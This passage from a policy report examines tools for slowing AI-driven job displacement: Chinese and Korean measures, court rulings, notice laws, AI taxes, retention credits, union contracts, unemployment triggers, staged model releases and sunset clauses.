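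The eastern province of Jiangsu may go further. In September, it said it would explore minimum rates of human participation in labor-intensive industries, though it has not published a rate, according to the Beijing News (新京报). Such a minimum would directly limit how far a factory could automate.

A commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily describes the aim as helping workers respond sooner, not slowing technology (袁, *AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”*, 2026). The guidelines refer to slowing displacement. These descriptions are consistent if China wants more firms to use AI but fewer of them to replace people with it. That may be hard to achieve. According to 虎嗅网, the online retailer JD.com plans to retrain 700,000 manual workers but expects robot maintenance to provide jobs for only about 10,000.

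### What Chinese courts have required

Existing Chinese labor law restricts employers more than the guidelines do. An employer may end a contract if a "major change in the objective circumstances", usually something like a relocation or merger, has made the contract impossible to carry out. Several employers have argued unsuccessfully that AI is such a change.

A technology company in Hangzhou gave an AI system the work of a quality-assurance supervisor named Zhou, who earned 25,000 yuan a month. The company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. A court found the dismissal unlawful, partly because a 40 percent pay cut was not a reasonable offer, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). A Beijing arbitration panel had earlier sided with a map-data collector, employed since 2009 according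 to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), because his employer had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive.

A Guangzhou court also ruled for a graphic designer named Wei, but the judge said that courts must decide case by case whether AI's effect on a job was unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control (央广网, *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法*, 2026). The company had already paid Wei about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of a month's notice, and the court added about 35,000, or roughly four months' pay. A firm that expected AI to do his work cheaply for years could afford that, so the ruling makes dismissal more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

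These cases also leave employers other ways to reduce their workforce. If AI lets three people do the work of ten, the job still exists, and 虎嗅网 warns that courts would struggle to rule that gradually cutting the other seven is unlawful. Employers can also stop hiring. In a simulation from *Displacement Is Endogenous*, AI reduced human employment by 12.2 jobs when firms could dismiss people and by 5.0 when they could not. The ban prevented a little over half the loss. The rest came from reduced hiring, which also accounts for most of the measured harm to young Americans.

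Enforcement is another weakness. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labor at Cornell University, says the state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labor laws rigorously (Michigan Public, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, 2026).

### China's drive to spread AI

Meanwhile, China has firm targets for spreading AI. Under the State Council's "AI Plus" plan (国务院, 2025), more than 70 percent of the potential market should be using new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. By the end of 2025, over 30 percent of manufacturers with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or about $3 million, had adopted AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Even the October guidelines include measures to make AI cheaper and easier for small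 firms to use.

An American government should therefore not expect China to match a general slowdown. But China's leaders also have reasons to avoid sudden layoffs. Nearly one in six Chinese people aged 16 to 24 could not find work in June, Michigan Public reports, and the country's five-year employment plan (*实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划*, 2026) treats preventing mass unemployment as a minimum requirement. Both governments might accept narrow measures that cost exporters little, such as advance notice of layoffs. The risk that China would not wait is therefore a weaker argument against requiring notice than against halting AI.

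### Falling behind in what?

A country can fall behind in AI capability, meaning what its best systems can do, or in adoption. Capability depends mainly on researchers, chips, electricity and money for training. If American insurers kept more clerks for three years instead of replacing them with AI, American developers could still build the most advanced models, and the armed forces could still use them.

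Deployment and development are linked because developers pay for research partly from sales and learn from how customers use their products. Suppose that a fifth of a developer's revenue comes from systems that replace staff, and that a limit delays half of those sales by a year. The developer would lose 10 percent of that year's revenue. That could hurt a company that relies on borrowing, but it would be far less damaging than a ban on training new models. Limiting only the uses that displace workers would reduce the loss further.

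Falling behind in adoption makes a country poorer for a time. Late adopters can often catch up, because they can buy better and cheaper systems and copy what worked elsewhere. Catching up is harder in export industries. If a country's software firms lose their foreign customers during a slowdown, their skilled staff may also leave, and the customers and staff may not return when the slowdown ends. This is a reason to exempt export industries, or at least to give them shorter limits, even though some of their workers would have less protection.

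The Chinese adoption figure of 30 percent covers larger manufacturers, while the American figure of about a quarter covers businesses of all kinds, so the two are hard to compare directly. Neither measures how much work AI does in these firms or how many people it replaces.

### How to measure the pressure to defect

Jiangsu could provide a test if it sets minimum rates of human participation. Researchers could compare its factories with similar ones in neighboring provinces before and after the rule. If investment and orders moved to those provinces within a year or two, the pressure to abandon a slowdown would be strong. If they stayed, a region could slow automation without losing much business, at least in industries with large, fixed factories. The same comparison for call centers would show how much more easily office work moves.

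For competition between firms, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competitors. They name customer support, software services and banks' back offices as places to start. Falling profits alone would not be enough evidence, because a price war can also cause them. Stronger evidence would be falling sales at firms whose customers had lost their jobs, while sales held steady at similar firms with customers elsewhere.

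Competitive pressure on AI developers would be easiest to see when one of them delayed or withdrew a product for any reason. Business customers' spending records could show how many switched to another developer, how quickly, and whether they came back. If few left during a delay of several months, a developer could give employers and workers more warning before a release without losing many customers.

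## Tools for controlling the pace

Governments, unions and AI developers already have tools that could slow the replacement of workers, though most were designed for other purposes. The tools differ in what they slow, who sets them, how they end and how they fail. Several delay layoffs but do nothing about hiring.

### South Korea's "robot tax"

In August 2017, the South Korean government announced smaller tax breaks for firms that bought automation equipment. *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, 2017) described the plan as a first move that might slow automation, and newspapers abroad soon called it a robot tax, although the government was still subsidizing robots. Until 2017, medium-sized firms could subtract 5 percent of a robot's price from their tax bills, and large firms 3 percent. From 2018, those rates were 3 and 1 percent, while small firms kept a 7 percent credit.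 A $100,000 robot therefore cost medium-sized and large firms $2,000 more. The government wanted to reduce inequality and help small firms compete, and the change had little to do with protecting workers from machines.

*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) found that automation investment fell sharply in industries where the change affected many firms. A later version of the study, in *Essays on the real effects of Taxation* (2026), estimates that robot installations fell by 28 percent relative to the same industries in Japan. That is a surprisingly large response to a price increase of about 2 percent, especially since only about a quarter of large firms used the credit. Other differences between the two economies may explain part of the drop.

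The effect on workers is less clear. The 2025 version reports that affected firms hired more people. In the 2026 version, the average effect on employment is indistinguishable from zero, and only firms that could easily raise money seem to have added staff. The Korean case is reasonable evidence that a smaller subsidy can slow robot purchases, but weak evidence that it saves jobs.

### What would an AI tax fall on?

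South Korea's tax office already had a list of the equipment that qualified, but an AI tax would have no such list. The usual industrial definition of a robot is a programmable machine that can move in three or more axes, which excludes all office software. California's legal definition of AI is so broad that a tax using it would fall on spam filters, because it covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce an output.

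A government could instead tax AI use, measured by tokens, computing power or revenue. Anthropic lists all three as options. Such a tax is easiest to collect from a few large sellers. A firm that runs a free model on its own computers buys no tokens, so it would not pay a tax on token sales.

A tax on AI use can also discourage uses that help workers while doing little to stop those that replace them. Suppose an AI system that costs $10,000 a year can replace a clerk who costs $50,000. A 10 percent tax reduces the employer's saving from $40,000 to $39,000, so the employer still has a strong reason to replace the clerk. The tax would have to reach 400 percent to remove the saving. Another employer spends $10,000 on AI that helps its staff produce an extra $10,500 of work. The same 10 percent tax raises the cost to $11,000, so this employer stops using it. When AI is very cheap, a modest tax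 on its use raises money more effectively than it slows displacement.

Taxing layoffs avoids the need to define AI. American states already charge many employers more for unemployment insurance after they lay people off, up to a cap. A higher charge would make employers pay for some of the harm each layoff does to other job seekers. But it would also hit struggling firms in a recession and make employers warier of hiring people they might later have to dismiss. The charge would not apply to firms that shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled.

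### Paying firms to keep their staff

Anthropic proposes multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles. The requirement that workers move into substantially different roles greatly affects the cost. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees would redeploy 80 people and lay off 50 without a credit. With a credit of $5,000 per person, it would redeploy 100 and lay off 30, saving 20 jobs.

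| Who qualifies for the credit | Cost | Cost per job saved |
|---|---|---|
| All 970 people who stay | $4.85 million | $242,500 |
| Only the 100 people who change roles | $500,000 | $25,000 |

Even under the narrower rule, 80 of the 100 credits pay for something the firm would have done anyway. The rule also gives the firm a reason to invent new job titles, and tax authorities struggle to police such claims. In September 2023, the US Internal Revenue Service stopped processing new claims for a pandemic credit that rewarded employers for keeping staff, because so many looked improper.

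A retention credit slows layoffs only at firms that choose to claim it, and those firms may lay people off when it ends. This is less of a problem if the workers have learned a different job by then, which is another reason to require real redeployment.

### Does longer notice help?

The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires most employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. A mass layoff generally means at least 50 people who make up a third of the staff at one site, or 500 people whatever their share of the staff. An employer that cuts a few jobs at each of many offices may owe no notice.

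The best evidence on longer notice comes from Sweden. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) studied office workers in private firms, many of whom have a right to six more months' notice if they are over 55 and have worked at the firm for ten years. It compared workers just above and just below that age. Those just above it received 2.6 months more notice in practice, on top of 6.7 months.

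The workers with longer notice found new jobs as soon as those with shorter notice, but more of them found one before leaving the old job. They stayed about 1.3 months longer with their employer and spent correspondingly less time out of work. Each extra month of notice also raised pay in the next job by about 1.7 percent. People seem to search more effectively while they still have a job, perhaps because they are freer to turn down a bad offer.

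Employers bore most of the cost. Productivity fell by about a third once a worker received notice, and some firms kept people in jobs that were no longer worth doing. Cederlöf and colleagues estimate that the longer notice produced gains worth 1.2 months' earnings per worker, or about 0.3 months' after costs. For someone who earns $5,000 a month, that is a $6,000 gain and a $4,500 cost. Stockholm University's *Longer layoff notices boost job quality and cut unemployment, but hurt productivity* (2024) adds that fast-growing industries might find the lost output too expensive.

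Some Swedish firms paid extra severance instead of giving the full notice. The severance did not raise workers' later wages, and it led them to take longer to find work. Employers in the United States can also pay workers to leave without notice, so a longer American notice period would help less if firms paid severance instead.

The Swedish results may not apply to a large wave of AI layoffs. They come from experienced office workers who already had long notice, and from a period without mass automation of office work. If millions of people received notice at once, they would compete for the same vacancies. Still, few measures that slow layoffs have such good evidence that their benefits exceed their costs.

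### American notice laws have added disclosure, not time

California came close to a stronger law in 2026. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required 90 days' notice when technology displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. At larger employers, displaced workers would have had the first chance to apply for other jobs. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

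Legislators removed all of this before the governor signed the bill in September. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), requires employers that already have to give notice of layoffs to state how many are due to AI or other automation, which tasks the technology will do and what kind of technology it is. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the size thresholds, the 60-day period and the penalties are unchanged. Unions sponsored the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A companion law requires a person to check dismissals that rely mainly on an automated system, but it doesn't stop employers from automating jobs.

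Since 2025, New York has asked employers reporting mass layoffs whether AI contributed. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer said yes in the first year. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Yet employers across the country have attributed more than 140,000 job cuts to AI in 2026. Some may be more willing to mention AI to investors than to a labor department.

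Connecticut began requiring similar disclosures in October. In New York, both houses passed a bill requiring businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's effects on hiring (Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026)). In late August, its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it. In Congress, the bipartisan AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies and federal agencies to report AI layoffs to the Labor Department. These measures don't delay layoffs, but better data would help a government decide when to use measures that do.

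### Reserving work for people

Illinois passed two laws in 2025 that reserve work for people. One bars anyone from offering AI as a substitute for a licensed therapist, though therapists may use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. The other bars community colleges from replacing a qualified instructor with AI, but instructors may still use it as a teaching aid. Brookings reports copies of the Illinois laws in Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, and bills in other states to protect media workers, teachers and truck drivers. A 2026 California law bars lawyers from giving AI core work such as drafting briefs, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

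These laws can protect the people who use a service or the workers who provide it. The therapy law mainly protects patients, who could be seriously harmed if a chatbot mishandled a crisis. That reason for the law would disappear if good trials showed that an AI therapist was as safe and effective as a person. A law meant to protect therapists' jobs would then become more important, because clinics would have more reason to replace them. Legislators who want both should say so, since otherwise nobody can tell when the law is no longer needed.

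A safety rule may also save few jobs. Suppose a state requires a doctor to approve every decision by a health insurer to refuse treatment. A doctor who used to decide 40 cases a day might approve 200 that AI has prepared. The insurer would then need a fifth as many doctors, and each case would get less than two and a half minutes of attention. To protect jobs, the law would have to limit cases per doctor, which might also make the review more careful.

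Reserving tasks for people keeps AI from completely replacing workers in one occupation without restricting the rest of the economy. The main danger is that the rule will outlast its purpose. Customers may also go elsewhere. For example, a clinic in Illinois cannot offer an AI therapist, but its patients can still talk to a general chatbot at home.

### What unions have won

The contract that Hollywood writers won in 2023 lets a writer use AI with the studio's consent but bars the studio from requiring it. A studio must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI, and AI output cannot reduce a writer's credit or pay. The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, which may protect more jobs than the AI clauses do. It does not require studios to make as many shows as before.

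Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in February 2025 that bars fully automated equipment. Employers may add certain semi-automated cranes, but must also add a worker for each new one. West Coast longshoremen made nearly the opposite bargain in 1960, when they accepted new machinery in exchange for guaranteed pay and early retirement. The newer contract protects jobs more directly, but it gives up more of the savings that could have paid for such guarantees.

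Collective agreements have two features that a legislature would find hard to copy. The people who negotiate them know the work in detail, so they can distinguish a crane that needs an operator from one that does not. The agreements also expire, so both sides have to reconsider the terms as the technology changes. The writers' contract ran until May 2026, and the dockworkers' runs until September 2030.

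Few workers exposed to AI belong to a union, so few can use collective bargaining to slow its deployment. In finance, for example, union membership is about 1 percent. In France, the government routinely extends industry agreements to firms that did not sign them, but American law has no general equivalent, so a union that wins strict limits on AI at one insurer may help that insurer's non-union competitors.

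### A trigger can fire too late

A legislature can agree on an automatic trigger before anyone knows how bad the damage will be. For example, Senator Ron Wyden's current bill would provide 52 weeks of unemployment benefits once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with 26 weeks or less today (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The same kind of trigger could start a limit on layoffs.

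In the invented example below, AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce over three years. Unemployment starts at 4 percent, and at most 1 percent of the workforce can find new jobs in each half-year.

| Half-year | Newly displaced (% of workforce) | Displaced so far | Still waiting for work | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
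| 4 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

A limit that starts when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent takes effect after two years, when 80 percent of the layoffs have already happened. If officials need another six months to confirm the figures and notify employers, 95 percent of the layoffs happen before the limit takes effect. Unemployment never reaches 10 percent, the level at which Anthropic would support slowing displacement. If a tenth of displaced workers immediately stopped looking for work, unemployment would peak at about 8.2 percent, so the 8.5 percent limit would never take effect either.

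A much lower threshold would cause false alarms, since US unemployment has been above 5 percent in most years since 1970. A trigger could instead respond to a rise in unemployment. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money when the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. In the example, that would happen soon after the first year, when about a fifth of the layoffs had occurred. But her indicator also reached that threshold in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed.

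The harm from a false alarm depends on what the trigger starts. A limit on all AI use during an ordinary recession would hold back firms trying to recover. Limiting only the speed of layoffs would do less harm and might do some good, since losing a job hurts people most in a recession, though it could still push weak firms into bankruptcy.

No unemployment threshold would work well for detecting the harm to young people. If 300,000 graduates a year failed to find a first job, the unemployment rate would rise by at most 0.2 percentage points, and by less if some went back to school.

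### Watching occupations instead

A government could also set a trigger for each occupation. Suppose hiring in customer support falls by 40 percent while hiring in similar occupations less exposed to AI falls by 10 percent. A rule that responds to a gap of 25 percentage points or more would take effect, possibly before any large layoffs. An ordinary recession is less likely to set off the rule because it compares occupations. It also accounts for people trying to enter the occupation, since it measures hiring.

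The United States lacks the data to run such a system well. The monthly household survey is too small to track most single occupations, and most states' payroll tax records do not include occupation. California's abandoned requirement to report hiring freezes would have filled part of the gap, but the final law provides only for a study of the subject by January 2028. Anthropic wants governments to set up a small unit that follows AI's effects industry by industry, and that unit would be a sensible place to compile the data.

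Testing many occupations also produces more false alarms. The government tracks about 800 occupations, so a test with a 5 percent chance of error would set off about 40 false alarms. Grouping similar occupations would reduce that number. Employers could change job titles to avoid a limit, and an occupation can shrink for reasons other than AI, such as imports or changing tastes. An occupation-level trigger is therefore better suited to opening an investigation, releasing extra training money or requiring longer notice than to imposing a ban.

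### What developers can control

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages over nine months because it worried about misuse. A developer could also stage a release to give workers time to adjust. It can decide who gets a new model first, how much each customer may use it, and whether the model may carry out long tasks alone or only answer questions. It can also tell colleges and employment agencies in advance which tasks the model will soon be able to do.

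After release, the developer has much less control. It cannot easily tell whether a customer is using the model to replace staff or to help them. Delaying a release also leaves existing models on the market. Employers still use those models for far fewer tasks than they could, so much of the next few years' displacement could happen without any new release.

Holding back a new system protects workers only until a rival or downloadable model can do the same job well enough. A law could require all domestic developers to release models in stages, but it could not stop foreign developers from publishing theirs. Staged release can give warning and perhaps a few months' delay, but it cannot spread job losses over a decade.

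### The tools compared

| Tool | What it slows | Who decides | How it ends | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI use | Mainly uses that save little | Legislature | Repeal or a falling rate | It discourages helpful uses and barely affects cheap replacement |
| Smaller automation subsidies | Purchases of listed equipment | Legislature | The subsidy returns | Software may not be on the list |
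| Credit for keeping staff | Layoffs at firms that claim it | Legislature and tax office | Fixed term | It pays for jobs that were never at risk |
| Longer notice | The date of each layoff, by months | Legislature | It can be permanent | Firms pay severance instead, and hiring can still fall |
| Reserved tasks | Full replacement in one occupation | Legislature or licensing board | Repeal | It outlasts its purpose |
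| Union contract | Whatever the two sides agree | Union and employers | The contract expires | Few exposed workers have one |
| Unemployment trigger | Depends on the measure it starts | Legislature, in advance | Unemployment falls | It fires late and misses newcomers |
| Occupation trigger | The same, in one occupation | Legislature, in advance | Hiring recovers | Poor data and chance alarms |
| Staged release | Access to the newest models | Developer | Full release | Older and downloadable models remain |

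Longer notice has the best evidence behind it and the least need for an end date, but it gives workers only months to adjust. Tools that could give them years need a way to end.

### Making a temporary measure end

The simplest method is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. California's requirement for a study of AI and hiring expires on January 1, 2029, but few people would fight to keep a reporting duty. Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped accepting new groups of workers when its authority lapsed in 2022, even though people were still losing jobs to trade. A licensed profession would have a much better chance of winning an extension than displaced workers, who are scattered and often poorly organized.

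Job protections are easier to end if they loosen gradually. Suppose a law limits yearly layoffs, and a firm with 1,000 employees wants to cut its staff to 500. If the limit is 5 percent of staff a year for three years, the firm still has 857 people when the law expires and can lay off 357 of them at once. If the limit rises from 5 to 10 and then 20 percent, the firm has 684 people at the end and 184 layoffs still to make. Some workers lose their jobs earlier under the second schedule, but fewer lose them when the law expires, so fewer have a reason to demand an extension.

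A law can also protect people instead of occupations, by covering only those who held the job when it passed. The protected group then shrinks every year, and newcomers gain nothing if the law is extended. But if 4 percent leave each year, half of the group is still there after 17 years, so the law would also need an end date. It would not help young people trying to enter the occupation.

If the money from an automation tax pays for a permanent program, everyone who depends on that program has a reason to keep the tax. Spending the money only on retraining that ends on the same date as the tax would avoid this.

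A measure that starts automatically also needs a maximum length. If AI raised unemployment permanently, a measure that ended only when unemployment fell would never end. The law could allow one short renewal if an independent agency first found that displaced workers were still taking much longer than usual to find jobs. A later legislature could change that condition, but it would have to do so openly and against published evidence.
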